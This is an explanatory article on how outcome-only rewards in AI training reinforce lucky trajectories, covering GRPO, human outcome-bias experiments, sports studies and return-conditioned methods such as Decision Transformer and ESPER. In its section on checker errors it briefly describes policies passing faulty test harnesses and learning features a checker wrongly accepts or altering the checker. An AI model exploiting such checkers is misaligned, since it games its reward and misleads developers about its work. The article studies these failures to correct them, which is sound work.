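# Outcome bias in reward signals: does AI training reward lucky trajectories?

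## What does it mean for training to reward luck?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make behaviour that scored well more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in the scoring programs, describes the method as central to building language models that reason well. Often the score depends only on how the attempt ended, such as whether the answer matched the key or the trade made money.

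Suppose two agents (AI systems that act on their own) are each offered an even-money bet that wins six times in ten. Both take it for the same reason, and both are right to, since the bet returns an average of 1.2 units for each unit staked. One agent wins and the other loses. Training that scores only results reinforces the winner's attempt and discards or discourages the loser's, although both agents knew and did the same things. If a third agent takes an even-money bet that wins only four times in ten and happens to win, its attempt earns the same score as the first winner's.

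### Decisions and their results

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the chooser knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. Decision analysts consider the distinction between a good decision and a good result basic. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote one of them, Edwards, as saying that "a decision is therefore a bet" and that its merit depends on the stakes and the odds.

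Crossing the quality of the decision with the quality of the result gives four cells. The statistician Mark Otto names them in Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for members of the American Statistical Association. The bets from the example above fill them in:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win: takes the 60% bet and wins | Bad beat: takes the 60% bet and loses |
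| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: takes the 40% bet and wins | Just deserts: takes the 40% bet and loses |

Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because the reward arrives before anyone notices the flaw in the process. A developer who scores only results gives good and bad decisions the same score when their results match, so a bad beat does damage too, by counting against a choice that the agent ought to make again. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, builds the same four cells for language-model agents from two interchangeable software tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80 to 93 per cent and the other with 50 to 70 per cent. Calling the more reliable tool is the good decision, even when it fails.

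Results still carry information. Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which a fair judge would use them. If the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result can suggest that the odds were poor from the start. If the odds themselves are unknown, the results of a series of similar decisions can help the judge estimate them, as repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck gradually show its share of red cards. Someone who already knows the deck is ordinary learns nothing about that share by drawing. Outcome bias means giving a result more weight in rating a decision than its information about the decision's quality justifies. Psychologists have studied this bias mainly in people.

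The deck is the better analogy for AI training. A system usually starts without knowing the odds and makes many similar decisions, so learning from results is not in itself a mistake. The worry is that training treats a particular result as stronger evidence than it is.

### Where luck enters

A policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, consisting of the situations the agent met, the actions it took and the result. The return is the total reward over that trajectory. If the only reward comes at the end, the return is that final score. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats the language model as the policy, the problem and the steps so far as the situation, and the next line of reasoning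 as the action. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) instead treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action.

In each turn of the training loop, a developer supplies a task, often with a reference answer or a set of tests. The policy acts, and the environment (everything outside the policy) responds. A checker, also called a verifier, decides whether the result counts as correct. The training procedure then updates the policy.

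Chance in the world enters through the environment's response, such as a die roll, a price movement or an opponent's card. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on reinforcement learning, allows for this by defining the environment as something that changes when the agent acts but can also change on its own. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test environment that isolates this kind of chance. The agent's first move leads to one of two branches, each a hundred steps long. The final action determines the reward on the "skill" branch, while a coin flip near the start determines it on the "luck" branch, whatever the agent does. A winning trajectory from the luck branch therefore contains nearly a hundred actions that had no effect on the win, and a procedure that reinforces the whole trajectory reinforces all of them.

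A lucky guess needs no dice. Arithmetic has fixed answers, and the environment of a model writing out a solution does nothing random: as Russo points out, each new token simply joins the ones before it. The luck is in what the policy happens to produce. Asked for 3 × 4 + 5, a model might write that 3 × 4 is 13 and that 13 + 5 is 17. Both steps are wrong, the errors cancel, and 17 is the right answer. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, define such a case formally. A trajectory with steps $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and final answer $\hat{a}$ is a flawed positive if

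$$\hat{a} = a^* \quad \text{and some step } x_t \text{ is logically invalid,}$$

where $a^*$ is the reference answer. The usual rule-based reward in their account is 1 for a matching answer and −1 for any other, so the cancelling errors earn exactly what a sound solution earns. "Flawed positive" and "lucky guess" overlap without being synonyms. A solution can contain a false aside on which its answer never depended, and that makes it flawed but hardly lucky.

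The checker brings in errors of its own. A false positive is a wrong result that the checker accepts. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, reports a plain example from an audit of the study's own code. For one set of programming problems the scoring program defined the function that ran the tests but never called it; for another it stored the tests as inert text. Programs could pass without facing a test, and several models had trained on that signal. Gupta and Joshi place such errors at four points:

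- the reference answer or label, which may be wrong or incomplete;
- the extraction of the answer from the response, and the checker's settings;
- the checker itself, whether a comparison rule, a test suite or a language model acting as judge;
- access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings.

Some errors are random, and these are luck in the everyday sense. Others recur whenever a response has a certain feature, and a policy can learn to produce that feature.

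Whether a lucky guess counts as a checker's error depends on what the developer meant to reward. For a developer who wants to reward sound reasoning, Gupta and Joshi count a right answer with faulty steps behind it as a false positive. Developers more commonly want a correct final answer, and by that standard the checker that accepts 17 has made no mistake. The distinction between kinds of luck matters because a fix for one can leave the others untouched. A perfect checker would still reward a bet that happened to win. Repeating the bet a thousand times would reveal its odds, but if a test suite reports a pass without executing, a thousand runs will all come back as passes.

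### Two ways to train on results

One family of methods imitates selected trajectories. The developer runs the policy many times, keeps the attempts that succeeded, and trains the model to predict the actions in them. Russo calls this success conditioning and finds it under several names, from the filtering of language-model answers to robotics. Uesato and colleagues, for instance, sampled 96 full solutions to each grade-school problem, filtered them by final answer and, in one version of the method, trained the model on every solution that passed. In Russo's notation the new policy is

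$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(A_t = a \mid S_t = s,\ R = 1).$$

In situation $s$, the new policy takes action $a$ at the same rate as the old policy did among attempts that went on to succeed ($R = 1$).

Return conditioning is a similar method that keeps every trajectory. The developer labels each trajectory with its return, trains the model to predict which action accompanied which return, and asks for a high return when using the model. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes the model as predicting which action usually came next, assuming that the desired outcome will happen.

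Both methods select trajectories by their results, which depend partly on the environment. A filter for success keeps two of the three agents described at the start: the first, which bet well and won, and the third, which bet badly and won. It removes the second from the data. A model trained on the remaining two can copy their actions but, in Russo's phrase, "cannot re-create the luck".

The other family, reinforcement learning in the narrower sense, also uses the failures. It updates the policy using the advantage, which is how much better an action or trajectory did than the average from the same starting point. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, explains that the update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, makes it less likely if the advantage is negative, and leaves the policy unchanged if the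 advantage is zero.

To compute an advantage, the procedure needs an average to compare with. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets it by sampling several attempts at the same task. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

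The mean is the baseline for each task, so attempts don't all earn a reward just because the problem is easy. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the differences and gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts ended the same way. Programmers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

In a group of four attempts, the policy chooses between the two bets each time and gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If two of the attempts win, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

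| Choice | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% bet | win | 1 | +1 |
| 60% bet | loss | 0 | −1 |
| 40% bet | win | 1 | +1 |
| 40% bet | loss | 0 | −1 |

The update encourages both winning bets equally, though one was a bad bet, and discourages both losing bets equally, though one was a good bet. These four attempts therefore don't push the policy toward the better bet. If all four had won, every reward would have equalled the mean, every advantage would have been zero, and the group would not have changed the policy. Four attempts is a very small group. Fetanat uses groups of eight, *DeepSeekMath* uses 64, and a training run contains many groups.

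The standard form of GRPO assigns an attempt's advantage to every token in it, so when a winning solution contains a blunder, training reinforces the blunder along with the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats this as an unsolved problem of credit assignment, because it is hard to tell from a single final score which tokens in a long answer were responsible. The problem gets harder as attempts get longer, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts the trajectories of language-model agents at 10 to more than 100 turns of interaction with the environment.

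### Scoring the result or the process

An outcome reward depends only on the final result of a trajectory. Process evaluation judges the steps or the reasoning, whether or not it also considers the result. For the sum above, an outcome reward gives full reward for 17, while a process evaluator marks the claim that 3 × 4 is 13 as wrong. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first step containing a major mistake, then labelled every earlier step correct and that step and every later one incorrect. A model trained on such labels to score each step is a process reward model.

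GRPO can use these scores too. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, a process reward model scores every step of every attempt, and GRPO normalises the scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. An early mistake and a later sound step can then receive different credit, even within one successful attempt.

A reward model can score each step and still reward luck if its training labels come from the final answer. Uesato and colleagues also trained a model this way, labelling every step in a solution as correct if the final answer was correct. The steps of a lucky guess were therefore labelled correct too.

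"Process" also means something somewhat different for a bet than for arithmetic. A careful reader can check on the page whether a line of arithmetic is valid. To judge a bet, the evaluator has to know or estimate the odds the agent faced and the alternatives it passed over, and then disregard the outcome.

This raises two questions. How much of the luck in its training results does a model learn when it makes many thousands of attempts instead of four? And which kinds of luck does judging the process instead of the result remove, given that the judge of the process can also be wrong?

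## Do people judge decisions by how they turned out?

Developers who want to reward good process often rely on people to judge it, as Uesato and colleagues did. If people rate the same decision higher when it happens to succeed, their ratings will reward luck even when they are meant to evaluate the process. Psychologists and economists have looked for this effect in written vignettes, games played for money and the records of professional sport.

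### Five experiments with known odds

Baron and Hershey told their subjects the odds the decision maker had faced, described the choice, and then gave the result. Knowing the odds kept subjects from using the result as a clue to what the decision maker knew, so any gap between ratings after success and ratings after failure was bias.

In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. The two versions appeared far apart in the questionnaire. The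 instructions included a reminder to rate "the decision itself, the quality of thinking that went into it".

Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. Students rated the decision higher in the successful version in 44 per cent of comparisons, higher in the failed version in 9 per cent, and equally in the rest. Many of them remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the gap.

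The other four experiments varied the decisions and the kind of rating:

| Experiment | Subjects | Decisions | What subjects rated | Effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical | The decision, −3 to 3 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical | The decision, −30 to 30 | +3.5 to +5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Money gambles | The decision, −30 to 30 | +9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical | The decision, −30 to 30 | +2.9 |
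| | | | The physician's future competence, 0 to 100 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 111 | Card draws | Willingness to let another student choose | More willing after wins, less after losses |

The gambles produced the largest effect on the 60-point scale. In one, a man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300, and a fair roulette wheel settles the gamble. Subjects knew that he had no further information. On average, they rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Even when he took the sure $200, they rated his choice 5 points higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won.

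The fifth experiment paired the better decision with the worse result. Subjects imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. For each of two draws, the student chose between an ordinary deck, half red, and a "mystery" deck of unknown make-up, and used each deck once. If the student starts with the mystery deck and draws red, that card is evidence that the deck is rich in red, so switching to the ordinary deck is a mistake. After a black card, switching is right. The losing student therefore decided better than the winning one, yet 13 subjects became more willing to let the winner choose for them and 1 became less willing. For the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing. The remaining subjects didn't change their minds.

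Most of the students did not think that results should count. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects of the first experiment whether they should have considered the outcome; seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, but all four had given higher ratings after successes. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked everyone whether the outcome should count, and still found the bias when they analysed only the ratings of people who called it irrelevant.

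Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons why people judge decisions by their outcomes. Judging by results is a useful rule in everyday life, and people may carry it over to cases where it doesn't apply. A death also draws attention to the risk of dying, which makes the arguments against surgery seem stronger. In their second experiment, they found some support for this explanation when a physician made the decision but none when the patient did, so it can explain only part of the effect. Some people also treat luck as a personal trait. One subject wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

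### A replication with 692 people

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting the data. Each participant read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. Participants had to answer four questions about the case correctly before rating it.

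| Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Gap in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These are large effects by the standards of psychology. The figures for the same cases in 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21, though Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, because the original students rated both versions. On average, participants still judged that operating was the correct choice when the operation failed, but they approved of the decision less strongly than when it succeeded.

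The replication differs sharply from the original in that most participants thought they should take the outcome into account. Their answers averaged more than 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 people answered on the "no" side. Those 44 showed the bias too, with a gap of 0.64 standard deviations, but in so small a group the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others were judging by a standard they accepted, whereas the Pennsylvania students fell short of their own. A developer who wants raters to disregard results therefore can't assume that the raters will see why they should.

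Participants also held the decision maker more responsible after a success than after a failure, and thought it more likely that most people would have made the same choice. In an exploratory analysis, this belief about what others would do accounted for about 15 per cent of the variance in the bias. The study used a single medical scenario. Every group learned the result before rating the decision, so the study can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

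### When a result is evidence

The main objection to this research is that people are often right to judge decisions by their results. Hershey and Baron (1992) themselves raised it against other researchers' studies in *Judgment by outcomes*. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised those studies for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias.

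Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a result ought to count. Suppose that a competent agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 70 per cent, and that a judge starts out thinking the two equally likely. After one success the probability that the agent is competent is

$$P(\text{competent} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56,$$

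and after one failure it is

$$P(\text{competent} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.25.$$

The failure changes the belief much more than the success does, because weak agents fail three times as often as competent ones, while competent agents succeed only about 1.3 times as often as weak ones. A judge who thinks much less of someone after a single failure may therefore be reasoning soundly. Longer records provide more evidence. Nine successes in ten attempts raise the probability of competence to 76 per cent, while seven in ten lower it to 18 per cent.

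The calculation changes when the judge already knows everything the agent knew. Let $x$ stand for the choice and all the information behind it, and $R$ for the result. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{competent} \mid x, R)}{P(\text{weak} \mid x, R)} = \frac{P(\text{competent} \mid x)}{P(\text{weak} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(R \mid x, \text{competent})}{P(R \mid x, \text{weak})}.$$

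If $x$ determines the chance of success, as it does for a bet on a fair roulette wheel, a competent agent and a weak one who make the same bet win equally often. The last fraction then equals 1, so the outcome should not change our estimate of the agent's competence.

Lipshitz objects that Hershey and Baron rely on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions produce bad results, a bad result must come from a bad decision. But the arithmetic above supports the probabilistic version, as long as failure is more common among bad decisions and the judge can't inspect the decision directly. Lipshitz also argues that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. That is fair, but there is reason to correct the judge only if it is a bias.

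In economics, Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle is a similar rule for pay. According to an article in The Conversation, it says that an employer should reward an imperfect signal of performance to the extent that it is likely to reflect performance. For example, a sales commission makes sense when the employer can't watch the salesperson work. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, cite another of Holmström's results, that when effort is observable, paying by results shares risk badly and weakens the incentive to work hard.

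Some subjects may have suspected that the physician knew more about the patient than the vignette mentioned. In both the original experiment and the replication, the effect was larger when the physician decided than when the patient did, which fits that suspicion. In Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, subjects were told that the physician had no further relevant information, and the effect for physicians' decisions about surgery was about 3 points, compared with about 5 in the second experiment. But hidden knowledge can't be the main explanation, because the effect was largest for the roulette gambles, which left the least room for it.

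### Narrow results in professional sport

Unlike people judging vignettes, professional coaches have money and their jobs at stake, and sport supplies thousands of results that chance could easily have reversed. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, compared what NBA coaches did after narrow wins and after narrow losses. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price explains that the two should carry almost the same information, because teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical winning rates over the five games before and the five games after. Yet across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

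*"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, a BYU News article from the researchers' university, reports a bigger gap, with teams making changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The two accounts may be based on different margins of victory. The researchers estimated through modelling that the hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

Free throws give a cleaner test, since defenders may not interfere with the shot and a coach has little influence over how well opponents shoot. A team takes about 25 free throws a game, so an opponent that makes 80 per cent of them instead of 70 gains two or three points. Price reports that after such a game, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters. The effect is small, but coaches should not have responded to the opponent's luck at all. Betting markets couldn't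 predict this luck either. It correlated strongly with the final margin but hardly at all with the point spread that bookmakers set beforehand.

*Replication* (2023) confirms the pattern in the NBA and extends it to women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though the effect has weakened over time in some instances. However, a coach's decisions don't reflect only the coach's own judgement. NBA teams often dismiss coaches mid-season after a run of losses, and a coach who fears this may change the line-up to be seen doing something. In that case, the bias is at least partly the employer's.

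When a football shot hits the goal frame, a few centimetres of luck can decide whether it goes in. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied such shots, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched each scoring shot with misses taken within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. The scorers still got much higher match ratings from journalists and more playing time from their coaches in the next match.

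A journalist can defend the higher rating by arguing that the goal helped the team, whatever its cause. The extra playing time is harder to defend. Its value depends on how the player performs next, and Gauriot and Page found that neither better performance after the goal nor better expected performance in the next match explained it.

### Paying to punish bad luck

Brownback and Kuhn built a game in which the judge sees everything, which never happens in the field. One player, the agent, starts with $13. The judge, called the principal, wins $6 if a six-sided die lands on one of her winning numbers. She begins with one winning number, and the agent can buy her up to four more at 50 cents each, which raises her chance from one in six to as much as five in six. She always sees how many he bought. She can then reduce his earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar.

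In the experiment, 266 subjects played the game for 13 rounds, changing partners each time so that nobody could build a reputation. When principals saw both the purchases and the roll, they deducted about $1.50 on average after losing and $0.50 after winning. At the same level of effort, principals punished a bad roll as much as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations.

Disappointment or envy might explain why a principal who has just lost $6 punishes the agent. To test this, the researchers recruited third parties online who had no stake in the roll and had to spend their own money to punish. They punished bad luck as heavily as the principals had. Another group saw one round of an agent's play and guessed how many numbers the agent bought on average over the whole session, with a $1 prize for coming within 0.10. These judges guessed lower when the roll had gone badly, by as much as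 if the agent's effort had been a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The roll changed their opinion of the agent, even though the agent could influence it only through the purchases, which the judges could already see. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports a similar tendency in newer experiments, in which people attributed success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance.

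Misplaced punishment made agents less likely to repeat the best choice for the pair, which was to buy all four numbers. After a $1 deduction, agents who had bought all four bought an average of 0.19 fewer in the next round, while those who had bought fewer than four bought 0.12 more.

### Choosing what will look good afterwards

People who expect to be judged by results may change their decisions in advance. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) found across nine experiments that people pay more to improve a high chance of success than to improve a low one by the same amount. For example, they will pay more to go from 80 to 90 per cent than from 10 to 20 per cent. Lewis and Simmons suggest that people expect the cost to feel justified if they win, even when the spending made no difference.

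They tested the assumption behind this with an imaginary raffle in which participants paid $10 for ten extra tickets out of a hundred. Some already held 60 tickets and won with one of those, while others held 30 and lost despite the extra ten. The extra tickets didn't affect the result in either case, but people still judged the purchase more favorably when they had won.

The economist Loewenfeld models agents who choose between lotteries for someone else, the principal. He predicts that a biased principal can reward the option the principal likes least, if that option usually gives the higher payoff. Suppose lottery B pays the number rolled on a die, in dollars. Lottery A pays $6.50 on a one, and 50 cents less than B on any other number. A is better, since its six possible payoffs run from $1.50 to $6.50 while B's run from $1 to $6. But B pays more on five rolls out of six, so a principal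 who compares the two payoffs after each roll and blames the agent for getting the smaller one will push the agent towards B.

### Can a judge learn to ignore the result?

In Baron and Hershey's experiments, people still showed the bias when they were told to rate the thinking and not the outcome, and even when they themselves believed that outcomes were irrelevant. A more specific prompt may work better. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others, who reduced the bias by drawing attention to the decision maker's intentions before the rating. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that people don't normally think about how a result affects their judgement, but can do so when a question makes them consider the reasons for the decision.

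Hiding the result works even better, provided that the judge can't decide whether it is hidden. In one version of Brownback and Kuhn's game, principals learned the roll only after deciding on the punishment, and their punishments responded twice as strongly to effort. This amounts to holding agents accountable for process alone. This version doesn't show whether agents work harder for a judge who can't see results, because the agents didn't know what the principal would see.

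Principals did not protect themselves from the bias when they could choose whether to see the roll. Nearly 90 per cent looked when it was free, and 30 per cent were willing to pay to look, though they already knew exactly what the agent had done. When agents controlled the information, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad, and 64 per cent were willing to pay to reveal it. The agents evidently understood the bias better than the principals did. Using a disinterested third party, the usual remedy when a judge has a stake, did not help because the third parties were just as biased.

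Hiding results also removes useful evidence when the judge doesn't know the odds. In the example of the competent and the weak agent, a judge who sees no results never moves from 50 per cent. Hiding the outcome makes sense when the judge can see what the agent knew and chose. Otherwise, it makes sense to collect many outcomes.

People who label data for AI training may be in either position, and those who rate a trade or a medical recommendation may know how the case ended. The experiments described here didn't test such labellers, so they don't show how large the bias is among them or whether training in the task reduces it. Mechanical Turk workers, who also do small rating tasks for pay, showed a large bias. A developer could measure it by giving two groups of labellers the same decision with opposite outcomes, and could limit it by collecting ratings before revealing the outcome.

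## Why does imitating high-scoring trajectories fail when chance affects the score?

People tend to give a decision credit for the luck that followed it. A neural network can learn the same error if each action in its training data is labeled with the result that followed. Return conditioning uses such labels, and the method is simple enough that the effect of chance can be calculated by hand.

### Asking for a good result

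Many reinforcement learning methods predict how much reward an action will bring. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making reward an input instead, so that the developer specifies a desired reward and the network outputs the action. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a closely related method at the same time and explained why it might work. A trajectory that earned 40 points is a perfect example of how to earn 40, even when the goal is 100, so every attempt can serve as training data if it is labeled with the reward it earned.

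Their procedure gives the policy a target return and lets it make an attempt. The procedure then labels each step with the return that actually followed, retrains the policy, moves the targets towards the highest returns seen so far, and repeats.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT language models. The model learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything out during training. Each step of a recording consists of three items in this order: the return-to-go (the total reward from that step to the end), the situation, and the action. The model learns to predict each action from what comes before it. To use the model, the developer enters a target for the total reward, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the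 target becomes 7.

In effect, the model has learned which actions usually led to a given result. In some tasks that is enough. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a small network of points, with a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal. When they asked for the highest possible return, it produced the shortest path, although it had been shown no expert routes. On nine sets of recordings from simulated running, hopping and walking robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading conventional method, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of all the recordings averaged 46.4. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions".

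That description assumes that an action followed by a good result is a good way to get one. This is true in the network of points, because the same steps always lead to the same place.

### Two gambles and a safe option

Paster and colleagues built a one-step environment in which the assumption fails. The agent has three actions, and each gamble wins half the time:

| Action | Payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|
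| Large gamble | +5 or −15 | −5 |
| Small gamble | +1 or −6 | −2.5 |
| Safe option | always +1 | +1 |

The recordings come from a policy that picks each action a third of the time. The safe option is plainly the best choice, and a developer who knows that it pays 1 might ask the model for a return of 1. The large gamble never pays 1, the small gamble does so half the time and the safe option always does, so by Bayes' rule

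$$P(\text{small gamble} \mid \text{return} = 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac13 \times 0 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times 1} = \frac13.$$

The model takes the small gamble a third of the time and the safe option two thirds of the time. Its average return is

$$\tfrac13 \times (-2.5) + \tfrac23 \times 1 \approx -0.17.$$

The same calculation gives the behaviour for every return in the recordings:

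| Return requested | Actions taken | Chance of getting that return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Large gamble | 50% | −5 |
| 1 | Small gamble ⅓, safe option ⅔ | 83% | −0.17 |
| −6 | Small gamble | 50% | −2.5 |
| −15 | Large gamble | 50% | −5 |

Asking the model for the best result in the data, 5, produces the same behaviour as asking for the worst. That behaviour also scores lower on average than random choice, which averages −2.17. Asking for 5 does raise the chance of getting 5, from one in six under random choice to one in two, which is consistent with Russo's proof that imitating successes cannot lower the success rate. The average still falls because every loss of 15 has a different label, so it doesn't affect what the model does when asked for 5.

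### More data and better targets

Suppose the recordings contain 600 attempts, 200 of each action. About 100 of the small gambles pay 1, as do all 200 safe choices, so the model learns to take one small gamble for every two safe choices. Six million attempts would only make that ratio more precise. Paster and colleagues trained a return-conditioned agent on varying amounts of data and found that it did not improve with more data. After training on 100,000 steps of random play in the gambling environment, its best average score was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs, which is compatible with the calculated −0.17.

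Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. With unlimited data and a network that fits them perfectly, a model asked for return $g$ in situation $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that made the recordings. The fraction compares how often the action led to exactly this return with how often the return occurred overall. What the action costs when it fails does not appear in the formula, whereas the habits of the old policy do. If the recorded policy had taken the small gamble eight times as often as the safe option, a model asked for 1 would gamble 80 per cent of the time.

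Choosing a better target reward sometimes helps. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) give an example in which one action has a 1 per cent chance of yielding a reward of 100 and another always yields 10. The model chooses the first action when asked for 100, even though its average reward is only 1, and the second when asked for 10. But the developer has to know beforehand that 10 is the most an agent can reliably get, and finding that out is much of what training was supposed to do.

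In other cases no target score works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a good action that nearly always scores 1 and a bad one that nearly always scores 0, with data from a policy that nearly always chose the bad one. Suppose the good action scores 1 in 90 per cent of attempts, the bad one does so in 10 per cent, and the old policy chose the good action 10 per cent of the time. Then 1,000 attempts include about 90 scores of 1 from each action. A model trained on these attempts and asked for 1 chooses the two actions equally often and scores 1 half the time, when it could do so 90 per cent of the time. It does even worse when asked for 0, the only other possible score.

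Half is still much better than the old policy's 18 per cent, so imitation has improved the policy but left it well short of the best one. Yang and colleagues ran this test with 1,000 recorded attempts and several different odds. Return conditioning ended up favouring neither action every time, and so did success conditioning, which imitates only the winning attempts.

### When a target is within the agent's control

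Paster and colleagues prove which requests a model of this kind can reliably fulfil. Their theorem covers any label $I(\tau)$ computed from a trajectory $\tau$, of which the return is one example. They call a target $z$ consistently achievable if a policy asked for $z$ produces a trajectory with that label every time. Assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit, this holds for a target that occurs in the recordings if and only if, at every step,

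$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\ I(\tau) = z).$$

The left side is the probability of the next situation given everything that has happened so far. The right side is the same probability given also that the attempt will end up with label $z$. The two are equal when knowing the label gives no extra information about the environment's random transitions.

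The small gamble fails this test because its chance of paying out is one half, but it pays out every time in the recordings labelled 1. A model trained on those recordings learns to act as if the gamble always pays out, which no policy can make true. In an environment without chance, the history and the action determine what comes next, so the two sides are equal for every target. This is why the method found the shortest path through the network of points.

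This guarantee holds only if the policy sees the whole history. Yang and colleagues show why with an environment that involves no chance. An agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and the label records whether they match. A policy that sees only its present situation can't base the second choice on the first, so when given the label for a match, it produces one only half the time.

The theorem's condition concerns whether a result will repeat, and a lucky guess in arithmetic meets it. The model that got 17 from two cancelling errors will get 17 again whenever it writes the same lines. A wrong answer that a faulty checker always accepts also meets the condition. A remedy built on this theorem therefore corrects for chance in the world, but not for cancelling errors or faulty checkers.

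### Replacing the return with an average

The theorem suggests keeping the method but changing the label, so that two attempts that differ only in chance outcomes should get the same one. Paster and colleagues' version, ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), has three stages.

1. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters, while a second tries to predict each next situation from the history and the cluster. The first network adjusts the clusters to make this prediction worse. If a cluster contained only winning gambles, its label would help the second network predict a win, so training breaks such clusters up. Putting every trajectory into a single cluster would also defeat the prediction, so the first network has a further objective: its labels must help to predict the agent's actions.
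2. Another network estimates the average return of the trajectories in each cluster.
3. The developer trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy, using the cluster's average in place of the return that the trajectory happened to earn.

In the gambling environment, each of the three actions ideally forms its own cluster. Every small gamble is labeled −2.5, whether it won or lost. Only the safe option is labeled 1, so a model asked for 1 always takes it.

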